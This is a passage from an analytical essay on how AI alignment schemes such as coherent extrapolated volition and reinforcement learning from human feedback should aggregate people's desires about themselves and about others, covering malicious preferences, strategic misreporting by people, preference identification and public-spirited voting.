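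Better information would remove some desires about other people. Harsanyi describes how people acquire likes and dislikes through a largely unconscious learning process that sometimes goes wrong. Someone who had a bad teacher may resent a stranger years later for having a similar accent. But someone who had a good teacher may like a stranger for the same reason, and better information would undermine that liking too. Harsanyi also dismisses preferences people talk themselves into because they seem fashionable or sophisticated, which could include some of the concern people profess for distant strangers.

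Philosophers' theories of idealised desire don't guarantee that malicious desires will disappear. Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton identified a person's good with what a fully informed version of that person would want their actual self to want. Neither test excludes a desire because it would hurt someone. Harsanyi says that if a drug addict decides after careful reflection not to give up the drug, we have to accept this as the addict's informed preference. The same reasoning would apply to a grudge. Harsanyi evidently didn't expect information to be enough, since he proposed excluding malice from the social sum as a separate step.

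In Fred's case, CEV also relies on his existing disapproval of hatred. That is why he gives up his wish to kill Steve, and more facts about Steve might not have changed his mind. Suppose Fred's brother George hates Steve just as much, knows everything about him, and is proud of hating him. Growing up further with other people might soften George, but it could also harden him. Apart from that, nothing in CEV removes a hostile desire that its owner endorses and that doesn't rest on a mistake.

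*Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* (2026) accepts that such people can exist but argues that they are rare. Dictators do many cruel things to stay in power, which they wouldn't need to do if they could have whatever they wanted. They also have friends, and most of them probably want a world full of people living happy human lives. Commenters were less optimistic, arguing that some people seem to enjoy crushing others for its own sake, and that a believer who thinks justice requires hell might still want hell to exist after losing their belief in God.

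One commenter suggested that sadists may only want the feeling that cruelty gives them, since they would probably stop if being cruel started to feel awful. A machine could then supply the feeling without any victims. But if George wants Steve to actually suffer, an illusion won't satisfy him, just as an illusion of a happy child wouldn't satisfy a loving parent.

Nobody has good evidence about how common such people would be. One commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), a reply to the Putin post, guesses that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy, but puts the chance at about 10% for someone who ends up ruling the world, because psychopaths are more likely to seek power.

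### Why a few hostile people could be enough

Even if only 1% of people still wanted to hurt others after idealisation, that could be too many. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, assumes that the machine has idealised everyone perfectly, and that a few fanatics still want everyone else to suffer as much as possible for being heretics. The parliament's delegates have to bargain as if a randomly chosen vote would decide the outcome, so without a deal the fanatics would have a small chance of getting exactly what they want. The heretics fear this so much that they agree to a lesser punishment, which could still be terrible.

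In 2023, Yudkowsky added a note to the Arbital article accepting the objection. His numbers show how it works. Suppose that for everyone except the fanatics, the best future is worth 1, an empty future is worth 0, and the future that the fanatics want is worth −100. If 1% of people are fanatics, a random vote is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to each of the others. This is worse than an empty future, so they would let the fanatics have all the world's resources in return for not hurting anyone. If only 0.1% are fanatics, the random vote is worth about 0.9, and the fanatics could still demand about a tenth of what the future is worth.

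This argument depends on the random vote. If we instead scale each person's utilities from 0 for their worst future to 1 for their best and add them up, the fanatics' favourite future loses by 99 to 1. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use the random vote as the starting point for bargaining. Cederborg points out, however, that simply dropping it would let a narrow majority do whatever it liked to everyone else. Cederborg also objects more broadly that a system that does what a group wants gives an individual, such as Steve, almost no control over which desires about him it adopts. Under CEV, whether Fred's hatred of Steve counts depends on whether Fred wants it to, and Steve has no say in that.

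Cederborg's remedy is to count a desire about Steve only if it expresses concern for his well-being or if he would approve of counting it. This is laundering applied after idealisation. It would exclude the fanatics' desires, but it would still count those of the four neighbours who think the headscarf oppresses its wearer. Because they are concerned about her well-being, their desires would count even if she disapproved.

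A reviewer of Cederborg's post noted that the problem could arise even among five people deciding about cake and spanking, if one of them is a sadist, so it doesn't require an extreme scenario. The reviewer also doubted that a real superintelligence's goals would be as tidy as those in the thought experiment.

### What if most people are selfish on reflection?

Yudkowsky took selfishness more seriously than hatred. If 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to ignore the other 20%. They might also let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, since selfish people would lose nothing by it. He considered these real possibilities but refused to rule them out by giving the system a list of rights. He expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong, and he thought that fixing the outcome in advance would amount to taking over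 the world. At most, he would appoint a "Last Judge", who could accept or reject the result but not change it.

The Arbital article adds a fallback. The system first works out what everyone would want. It then works out what the project's contributors would want, weighted by their contributions, and gives them as a group a single yes-or-no vote on the first result. If they reject it, the system starts again, but leaves out any part of a person's extrapolated desires that would lead that person to ignore others if given the power. The contributors vote again, and if they still object, the system shuts down. According to Yudkowsky, people who would disregard everyone else have no good complaint if the system leaves out that part of them.

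Selfish people normally gain influence when altruists care about them, and the fallback would take away much of that influence. But it applies only if the contributors reject the first result, and it gives them a power over the outcome that nobody else has. It also relies on a moral judgement about which desires deserve to count, a judgement Yudkowsky had hoped to leave to the extrapolation.

### Would idealised people agree about how much each person matters?

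Suppose reflection led everyone to give person *j*'s personal utility the same weight, *w*ⱼ. Each person's total utility would then be

*U*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*p*ⱼ,

which is the same for every *i*. If we add these total utilities, giving person *i*'s any positive weight *k*ᵢ, we get

Σᵢ *k*ᵢ*U*ᵢ = (Σᵢ *k*ᵢ) × (Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*p*ⱼ).

The first factor is the same for every option, so the sum ranks the options as each person does. It no longer matters whether we count all of people's desires or apply the shared weights to their personal desires alone. Averaging, the geometric mean and repeated weighting all return the shared weights. As long as those weights are positive, the Pareto condition and individual sovereignty don't conflict.

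Agreement doesn't guarantee impartiality, though. Everyone could agree that Sarah counts double. When Ann and Bob kept averaging their weights, they ended up agreeing completely that Bob counts 50 times as much as Ann, because he had given her so little attention. If extrapolated people influence one another as they grow up together, they could agree for the same reason.

Complete agreement is also incompatible with satisfaction-directed concern in the linear model. Two people's total utilities are proportional to *p*₁ + *ap*₂ and *bp*₁ + *p*₂. These always rank options the same way only if *ab* = 1, but then the equations have no unique solution. People who agree completely must therefore care directly about each other's personal utility.

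Partial agreement would still help. In the town with groups of 90 and 10, people gave members of the other group half the weight they gave members of their own, and a majority member counted for 38% more than a minority member. If reflection raised that half to three quarters, the gap would fall to 16%. The gap would disappear if the two weights were equal, even though everyone would still care far more about themselves than about anyone else.

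Yudkowsky expects extrapolation to reduce many disagreements, because he thinks they come from different guesses about facts, poor reasoning, or impulses that people would rather not have. But he thinks it quite unlikely that there is a single moral theory for everyone to discover. The philosopher Michael Smith argued that when we talk about what people have reason to do, we presuppose that fully rational people would converge. Even if he is right that we presuppose this, fully rational people might not converge.

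Partiality is the hardest case. A parent who cares more about their own child than about a stranger's usually isn't making a mistake about the stranger's child, and most parents would probably want to go on loving their own child more. People who know the same facts could also disagree about how much weight each person should get. A commenter on the Arbital article imagines Alice, who wants equal weight for everyone now alive; Carol, who is rich and wants weight to follow current influence; and Evelyn, who has many children and wants to include future generations.

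CEV would leave people's options open where they disagree. That works for pizza toppings, but the last place in a medical trial can go to only one person. Yudkowsky discusses a similar problem in which two people want juice and you can only bring one kind. If they don't both like any one juice, he suggests choosing one that one person likes and the other doesn't much mind, and flipping a coin or something similar to decide who wins. This is sensible, but it is a rule for weighing one person's desires against another's, which idealisation was supposed to make unnecessary.

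### Loops between idealised people

Idealising each person separately doesn't remove the loop between them. Suppose the parent wants the child to get what the child would want on reflection, and the child wants the same for the parent. The equations are the same as before, except that the personal utilities and coefficients are now idealised. They give sensible totals only if the product of the two coefficients is below 1. If reflection makes people kinder, this condition is harder to meet. When both coefficients rise from 0.5 to 0.9, the factor 1/(1 − *ab*) rises from 1.33 to 5.26, so any error in estimating someone's personal utility has about four times as much effect on that person's total.

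Someone once asked Yudkowsky whether his moral philosophy was that he wants whatever everyone else wants. He asked in reply where the "base-case recursion" would be. In other words, the chain has to end with somebody wanting something for its own sake. The two lovers who each want to eat wherever the other likes have the same problem, and knowing more about restaurants wouldn't solve it.

Idealisation also creates a second circularity. If people grow up together, what I would come to want depends on what you would come to want, and the reverse. Two rivals might forgive each other if either did so first, or they might stay enemies for ever, and both outcomes could be stable. Yudkowsky discusses a version of this problem for one person. We cannot define wisdom as whatever you would call wisdom if you were wiser, because that would be circular. But we can ask what you would call wisdom if you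 knew more, put the same question to that wiser self, and continue until the answers stop changing. This gives the process a starting point, but it does not guarantee that every route leads to the same answer.

Commenters on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* disagree about whether the route by which someone's desires are idealised affects the result. One compares kindness to a taste for beer. Someone who dislikes beer has no strong reason to acquire the taste, while someone who has acquired it is glad they did, so both attitudes are stable. Another replies that tastes rest on hidden beliefs about what is good for us, and that someone who had taken everything into account would revise their old beliefs in light of the new ones, whatever order they came in. This reply is plausible for a dislike based on false beliefs about a group of people, but less convincing for George, whose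 hatred of Steve doesn't seem to be a conclusion he drew from evidence.

### Does the order matter?

Whether we idealise desires before or after aggregating them can change the result. Suppose Ann and Bob want to bet 10 units of utility against each other, and each loses 1 unit to a bookmaker's fee whoever wins. Each is 80% sure of winning, so each expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 5. If we aggregate first, the Pareto condition requires the collective ranking to favour the bet. If we first tell them that the chances are even, each expects to lose 1, and neither wants to bet.

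The effects of false beliefs are hard to correct after aggregating, because a collective ranking doesn't show which false beliefs went into it. A commenter on *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues that asking what people prefer on bad information is pointless if the machine can apply their utilities to better estimates. That is a good reason to correct beliefs before adding up preferences.

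For desires about other people, we also have to decide whether they refer to what the other person actually wants or what he would want if he were informed. Harsanyi's patient with pneumonia wants medicine B, but if he knew the facts he would want medicine A. Suppose getting the medicine he wants is worth 10 to him, and three friends each have a coefficient of 0.5 for his satisfaction. If we idealise the patient's desires but the friends want him to get what he actually asks for, B wins by 15 to 10, because the friends' respect for his wishes outweighs his own informed preference. If the friends want him to get what he would want on reflection, A wins by 25 to 0.

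We can't assume that the friends' idealised selves would choose the second kind of concern. They would know that A is the better medicine, but they might still think that people should make their own decisions. So idealising everyone doesn't tell us whether people would want others to get what those others want now or what they would want on reflection.

### People who change themselves for strategic reasons

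Idealisation seems to help with one incentive problem. In the coalition that averaged its members' utilities, people had a reason to delay becoming altruists until they had joined. One response is that changing yourself strategically may change your values but shouldn't change your extrapolated desires. On this view, those desires should reflect your general strategy for changing yourself in different situations, not the particular person you have turned yourself into.

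If this is right, it shouldn't usually matter when someone joins the coalition. A newcomer who started caring about the others only to strike a better deal would get the same weight as everyone else. People would also gain nothing by making themselves spiteful. But the argument doesn't help the generous sibling, who cares about the others for their own sake and would still have less influence than they do. It also requires a way to tell these two kinds of altruist apart. And if human concern for others evolved through something like bargaining, there is no earlier, purely selfish person to go back to.

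Other people can also change what someone wants. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, describes how a group could bias a system that adds up everyone's values, for example by forcing its rivals to assimilate or by killing them. Extrapolation might undo some of the effects of forced assimilation if it could recover what people would have wanted otherwise, but it couldn't restore the influence of the dead in a system that counts only the living. Baum also points out that teaching ethics changes people's values, usually for the better. Designers therefore need a standard for which changes to keep and which to undo. Baum argues that they cannot derive it from society's aggregate values, because the standard helps determine what those values are.

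## Can an AI system separate desires about oneself from desires about others?

Most policies for handling desires about other people, such as ignoring or discounting them, require a system to tell them apart from personal desires. Adding up total utilities seems to avoid this problem, but a system can still go wrong if it mistakes total utility for personal utility.

### Counting the same concern again

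People's choices reflect everything they care about, so a system that learns from choices learns about total utility. Suppose a week in the holiday cottage is worth 16 to the altruist, who values a selfish person's benefit at half its size, and 10 to the selfish person. From the altruist's choices, the system learns that the altruist values their own week at 16 and the selfish person's week at 5. Adding the selfish person's own 10 brings the total for the selfish person's week to 15, which is less than 16, so the altruist gets the cottage.

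Now suppose the designer assumes the system has learned only what people want for themselves. The designer knows that the altruist cares about the selfish person, and so adds another 5 on the altruist's behalf. The selfish person's week now scores 20 and wins, because the sum includes the altruist's concern twice.

A regulator could make a similar mistake when correcting an AI that serves one person. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment, where a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, where it considers everyone it affects. A directly aligned system considers other people only as far as its operator is altruistic. They argue that social alignment requires making systems count the costs they impose on others.

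Suppose the operator wants a party that benefits them by 11 and harms a neighbour by 10, and the operator gives the neighbour's loss a weight of 0.3. Their assistant learns that the party is worth 11 − 3 = 8 to the operator. If the regulator now makes the assistant subtract the neighbour's full loss of 10, the total is −2 and the assistant rejects the party, although the personal utilities sum to +1. The regulator meant to give the neighbour's loss a weight of 1 but gave it 1.3. The regulator should have had the assistant subtract only 7, but could work that out only by knowing how much weight the operator already gave the neighbour's loss.

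Indirect concern can also mislead a system. The grandmother in the earlier example has a coefficient of 0.5 for the parent, and the parent has a coefficient of 0.4 for the child. Her choices therefore give the child's personal utility a weight of 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4), although she cares about the child only through the parent. If the system treats this 0.2 as direct concern and then adds the indirect concern from the whole network, it counts the 0.2 twice and gets 0.4. To find the mistake, it would need to observe her choices when the parent no longer cared about the child.

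### Three people and three houses

Even a complete record of someone's preferences sometimes cannot show what they want for themselves. Mori gives an example in which three people must each get one of three houses, *a*, *b* and *c*. Person 1's total utility is 2 if they get *a*, 1 if they get *b* and 0 if they get *c*, however the other two people divide the remaining houses.

The obvious explanation is that person 1 likes *a* best and doesn't care about the others. But person 1 could also like *c* best and be giving it up for someone else:

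| Person 1's house | Total utility | If selfish: own house + others' houses | If devoted: own house + others' houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 2 | 2 + 0 | 0 + 2 |
| *b* | 1 | 1 + 0 | 1 + 0 |
| *c* | 0 | 0 + 0 | 2 − 2 |

The numbers in the last column fit someone who thinks *c* is the best house for anybody and who gives every other person's housing twice as much weight as their own. When this person takes *a*, the others get *b* and *c*, which is the best outcome for them.

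Asking person 1 about gambles doesn't help. Any gamble that gives them a 70% chance of getting *a* also gives the other two a 70% chance of getting *b* and *c*. Person 1's house never changes without changing what is left for the others, so we cannot tell which change they care about.

Milder kindness is just as hard to detect. Suppose person 1 likes *a* best, thinks the others do too, and gives each of the others' houses half the weight of their own. Person 1 still prefers *a*, but the differences in utility between the three options are half as large as for a selfish person. Since the scale of anyone's utilities is arbitrary, person 1's choices look exactly like a selfish person's. The ranking reverses only if person 1 gives each of the others' houses more weight than their own.

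A spare house solves the problem. Suppose we add a fourth house, *d*, and the other two people live in *b* and *d*. Person 1 can now choose between *a* and *c* without affecting anyone. The selfish person takes *a*, and the devoted person takes *c*. Because people can now move one at a time, we can compare all of a person's own outcomes while holding everyone else's fixed. If the person's preferences are separable, they determine the person's personal utilities, apart from the choice of unit and zero point. Subtracting the personal part from the total then gives the person's concern for others.

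Mori applies the same reasoning to schools, where having one more seat than students is enough. The reasoning is harder to apply to a system that pairs people, because changing one person's partner also changes someone else's.

Even if an allocation is possible, a system may never observe anyone choosing it. If the system learns from a town with no vacancies, it has no record of anyone moving into an empty house. And even when *c* is vacant, a devoted person might leave it empty in case a family moves to town, so their choice wouldn't show what they wanted for themselves.

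### When the other person doesn't mind

Dziewulski and Woźny propose looking at a person's choices between options that the other person involved likes equally. If a child has no preference between two films and the parent picks the comedy, the parent probably likes comedies. Dziewulski and Woźny define a parent's core preferences as the ranking the parent follows whenever the child is indifferent.

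This works only if the child could be indifferent between enough pairs of options. In one of Dziewulski and Woźny's examples, the child might have any of three rankings of *x*, *y* and *z*, and the only tie is between *y* and *z* in one ranking. The parent always prefers *x* to *y* to *z*. The tie shows that the parent's core ranking puts *y* above *z*, but nothing shows where *x* belongs, so *x* could be first or last. Dziewulski and Woźny prove that there is at most one core ranking if, whenever two of the child's possible rankings disagree about a pair of options, some possible ranking has that pair tied.

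However, core preferences differ slightly from personal desires because they can include desires about other people. A parent who wants their child to become a doctor will choose medicine for a child who has no preference between careers, so the parent's core preferences include this desire. Mori's test would exclude it because the test holds the child's career fixed.

### Watching people alone, and asking them

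Salehi-Abari and colleagues suggest comparing what people choose alone with what they choose with others. Someone who watches horror films alone but picks an action film when friends are there seems to be giving something up for them. Salehi-Abari and colleagues think this makes it easy to separate the two kinds of preference.

Comparing what a person chooses alone with what they choose among friends easily separates the two kinds of desire only if company doesn't change how much the person enjoys each film. Suppose that alone, the person values the horror film at 10 and the action film at 4, and that with friends they switch to the action film once it is worth 20 more to the friends in total. They seem to give up 6 so that their friends gain 20, which implies a concern coefficient (the weight they put on their friends' gains relative to their own) of 0.3. But if watching horror with people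 who hate it is worth only 7 to them, and the action film is still worth 4, they give up only 3 and the coefficient is 0.15. Politeness or the hope that the friends will return the favour could also explain some of the switch.

This method also works only for things people can choose alone. Shopping provides good evidence about what people want for their own use, since altruists and selfish people can buy the same things for themselves. People can't choose a tax system or a shared swimming pool individually, so there is no equivalent evidence for those.

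Salehi-Abari and colleagues also mention asking people directly. We could ask the swimmer's neighbour how much they would value the pool if nobody else could use it. That question is reasonable for a pool, but doesn't make sense for every desire. A parent can't easily say how much they want to be a good parent, leaving aside what happens to the child.

We can get a usable comparison of Carl's concern for Ann and Bob by asking whether he would rather bring about a given gain for Ann or another for Bob. If he instead says that he cares about Ann "7 out of 10", we cannot put the 7 into a sum because it has no unit.

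### Dividing money

Experiments can give people choices they don't face in ordinary life. For *Equity and Efficiency Tradeoffs in Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026), Bos, Drupp and colleagues recruited 357 participants in Hamburg and Magdeburg between July and October 2025. Each participant made 90 decisions about how to divide money among three people and 30 about how to divide it between two. Sessions took 31 minutes on average, and participants were paid about 24 euros.

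In a typical decision, participants chose their own income, and a formula then set the other people's incomes. The researchers varied how much the others lost for each token a participant kept. In some decisions, participants were spectators who received 25, 50 or 75 tokens whatever they chose, and divided money between two other people. These decisions are the reverse of the spare house, because they hold the participant's own outcome fixed while the others' outcomes change.

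Bos and colleagues use such choices to measure willingness to give and willingness to redistribute. Suppose a participant would give up 40 cents to raise each of the other two people's incomes by a euro, and 10 cents to move a euro from the richer of the two to the poorer. Dividing 10 by 40 gives 0.25, which measures how much the participant cares about equality between the other two compared with their total income. This ratio doesn't depend on how much the participant cares about their own income.

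The researchers then compared five models of people's preferences. In the first, people are purely selfish. In the second, people dislike having less than others and, to a lesser extent, having more. The third combines a person's own income with the group's average income and the income of its poorest member. The fourth treats everyone alike, including the person choosing, and gives extra weight to people with low incomes. The fifth, "nested" model combines the fourth with a separate weight on one's own income.

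In preliminary results, at least two models fitted equally well for 67 of 156 participants (43%). Some ties are expected because the nested model contains the fourth model as a special case. But the ties also show that 120 carefully designed decisions may not be enough to determine what kind of concern someone has.

The experiment also assumes part of the answer by treating the money a participant keeps as the personal part of their utility and the money others get as the rest. But a participant who keeps 20 euros to buy a present for their daughter would look selfish. Because nearly everybody wants money, the way people divide it doesn't show whether their concern for others is satisfaction-directed or outcome-directed. Generosity to strangers in a laboratory also doesn't show how much a parent cares about their child. The spectator decisions are probably the most useful part for designers,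 because they show how people compare others' gains when they have nothing to gain themselves.

### Reasons to misreport

People have a reason to understate their concern for others if an AI system adds up total utilities, and to describe that concern as something they want for themselves if the system counts only personal desires.

Suppose the swimming pool is worth 10 to the swimmer, costs other people 12, and is worth 3 to the neighbour for the swimmer's sake. If the town counts only personal desires, it shouldn't build the pool. But if the neighbour claims to want to swim, the counted benefits rise to 13 and the town builds it. People who dislike the headscarf could also claim that it gives them headaches. Such lies are hard to detect when people's choices alone don't show which kind of desire they have.

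*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) discusses a simpler kind of strategic answer. Suppose three people rate a chatbot's response from 0 to 10. Two of them give it a 6, while the third thinks it deserves a 3. If the system averages the ratings, an honest 3 gives a result of 5, but a dishonest 0 gives 4, which is closer to what the third person wants. If the system uses the median, the result is 6 either way, so the third person gains nothing by lying.

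We could use medians in the same way to decide how much people should count, but the results may be inconsistent. Suppose three people make these judgements:

| | Ann's gain compared with Bob's | Bob's gain compared with Carl's | Ann's gain compared with Carl's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| Person 2 | 1 time | 3 times | 3 times |
| Person 3 | 3 times | 1/3 | 1 time |
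| Median | 2 times | 2 times | 3 times |

Each person is consistent, since the first two numbers in each row multiply to give the third. The medians are inconsistent because they make Ann's gain worth twice Bob's and Bob's worth twice Carl's, but Ann's worth only three times Carl's. The geometric mean avoids this problem, but anyone can shift it by exaggerating.

There may be no complete solution. Mori cites a result by Michel Le Breton and Arunava Sen, who studied a similar setting in which any combination of individual outcomes is possible. They found that a rule never rewards lying if and only if each person decides their own outcome. Such a rule can't weigh one person's gain against another's.

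Experiments with real money make it costly for people to misrepresent their desires, but this reliably deters them only if nothing else depends on their answers. Someone might gladly lose a few euros by acting selfishly if this gave them more influence over an AI system that allocates housing.

### When voters care about everyone

In some cases, it may be better not to separate the two kinds of desire. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting*, study elections in which voters consider the common good as well as their own interests. A voter with public spirit γ ranks the options by

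(1 − γ) × the voter's own utility + γ × the average utility of all voters.

The voting rule uses only the rankings. Flanigan and colleagues judge the winner by the sum of everyone's own utilities, so in their model concern for others affects how people vote but not what counts as a good result.

Without public spirit, rankings can hide very large differences in how much people care. Suppose 50 voters get a utility of 1 from option A and 0 from B, while another 50 get 100 from B and 0 from A. The vote is a tie, so a rule that uses only rankings could choose A, although B's total utility is a hundred times higher. But A's supporters will switch to B if their public spirit γ is above about 0.02, because B's average utility is 50 and A's is only 0.5.

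The general argument is short. If a voter with public spirit γ ranks A above B, then A must be worth enough to that voter to make up for any advantage B has for the group. More precisely, if no utility is negative, A must be worth at least γ/(1 − γ) times the difference between B's average utility and A's. If at least half the voters rank A above B, then A's average utility is at least half that amount. Rearranging, B can be at most

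2(1 − γ)/γ + 1

times as good as A. This is 3 if γ = 0.5, and 19 if γ = 0.1.

With more options, the result depends on the voting rule. Copeland's rule chooses the option that wins the most head-to-head contests. If that option loses to the best one, it still beats or ties some third option that beats or ties the best one. The bound therefore applies twice and is squared, so the best option is at most 9 times as good as the winner if everyone's γ is 0.5, and at most 361 times as good if it is 0.1, however many options there are. With plurality voting, where people vote only for their favourite, the limit is *m*(1 − γ)/γ + 1 for *m* options, or 21 for twenty options when γ is 0.5. The Borda rule, which gives options points by their place in each ranking, does about as badly in the worst case.

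For Copeland's rule, the guarantee weakens only by a constant factor if up to half the voters are selfish. It also holds when people make moderate errors in estimating the common good. But the guarantee only limits how bad the worst case can be. Flanigan and colleagues prove that under any reasonable rule, more public spirit can lead to a worse result in some elections.

Public spirit is also impartial, unlike most of the concern in earlier examples. If A's 50 supporters cared only about each other, they would all still vote for A, however much they cared. Flanigan and colleagues hope that democratic deliberation can make people more public-spirited, and cite evidence that it increases empathy for people outside their own group.

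Even when everyone's concern for others is impartial, adding up voters' total utilities instead of using their rankings gives people's lives unequal weight. Each person's life has a weight of 1 minus their own γ, plus the group's average γ. If the average is 0.5, a selfish voter (γ = 0) counts for 1.5 and a completely public-spirited one (γ = 1) for 0.5.

*Metric Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (Bagheridelouee, Nilipour and colleagues, 2024) extends the model to decisions where voters and options are points in a space, and options closer to a voter are better for that voter. If everyone has the same γ, no deterministic rule can guarantee that the winner's total distance from the voters is less than 3 − 2γ times the lowest possible. The PluralityVeto rule guarantees that it is never more than 3 − 2γ times the lowest possible, so when γ is 0.5, the winner's total distance is at most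 twice that of the best option.

Bedaywi, Flanigan and colleagues (2025), in *The Distortion of Public-Spirited Participatory Budgeting*, study residents who vote on which public projects to fund. Public spirit helps less here because, even if everyone cares only about the common good, rankings of single projects don't show whether one expensive project is better than ten cheap ones together. With such rankings, the worst-case loss for any deterministic rule grows in proportion to the number of projects, *m*. If residents instead rank at most *m* well-chosen packages of projects, the worst-case loss falls to around the square root of *m*.

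### What AI systems do now

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on how reinforcement learning from human feedback combines the judgements of annotators, the people who compare a chatbot's answers. In the paper's formal model, each annotator has a single implicit reward function, which does not separate what annotators want for themselves from what they want for others.

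Suppose ten annotators compare a frank answer about alcohol with a cautious one. Six would rather get the frank answer themselves, but three of those six choose the cautious one because they worry about other readers. The data then show a 7 to 3 preference for caution, although the annotators prefer frankness for themselves by 6 to 4. A company that used the same data to personalise its chatbot would give those three people the cautious answer when they would rather have the frank one.

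The instructions given to annotators may affect whether they express desires about themselves or about others. Conitzer and colleagues note that developers ask annotators to choose according to criteria such as being "helpful", but an answer can be helpful to the annotator without being helpful to everyone else. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that people often attach conditions to their wishes, for example that a chatbot should do something only on request or in an age-appropriate way, and that binary comparisons lose these conditions. An adult who asks for age-appropriate answers is presumably expressing a wish mostly about other users.

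Halpern and colleagues also explain that the standard training method ranks answers as the Borda rule does, by how often a random annotator would prefer them to a random alternative. This assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score. But many developers first replace the annotators' judgements on each pair with the majority's choice, which turns the rule into Copeland's. If annotators are public-spirited, the results of Flanigan and colleagues give a reason to prefer Copeland's rule, since Borda's guarantee gets worse as the number of options grows and a chatbot has an enormous number of possible answers. This is only suggestive, because real annotators compare few answers and may not care about everyone equally.

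Newer methods do more to represent disagreement between people. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) models each type of user with a different reward function and then combines the functions. It argues that weighting people unequally needs a strong justification and is rare in practice. But if the reward functions include concern for others, weighting them equally still gives more weight to the lives of people who receive more concern from others.

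In 2024, Conitzer and colleagues proposed making the aggregation step explicit. One of their designs would predict how each member of a representative sample would rate an answer, and then combine the ratings using a rule the designers had chosen openly. In another, annotators would justify their rankings by citing principles from a fixed list, and the system would learn a separate rating for each principle. The second design could separate the two kinds of desire if the list included "good for me" and "good for other people", but Conitzer and colleagues don't propose this.

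No published method for training AI on human feedback seems to separate people's desires about themselves from their desires about others. The network model of Salehi-Abari and colleagues does separate them, but it is for group decisions and takes as given both people's personal preferences and how much they care about each other. A developer could start by asking some annotators which answer they would rather receive and which they would rather other people received. Where the two choices differed, the developer would at least know that a single label involved an unstated choice about whose preferences to follow.
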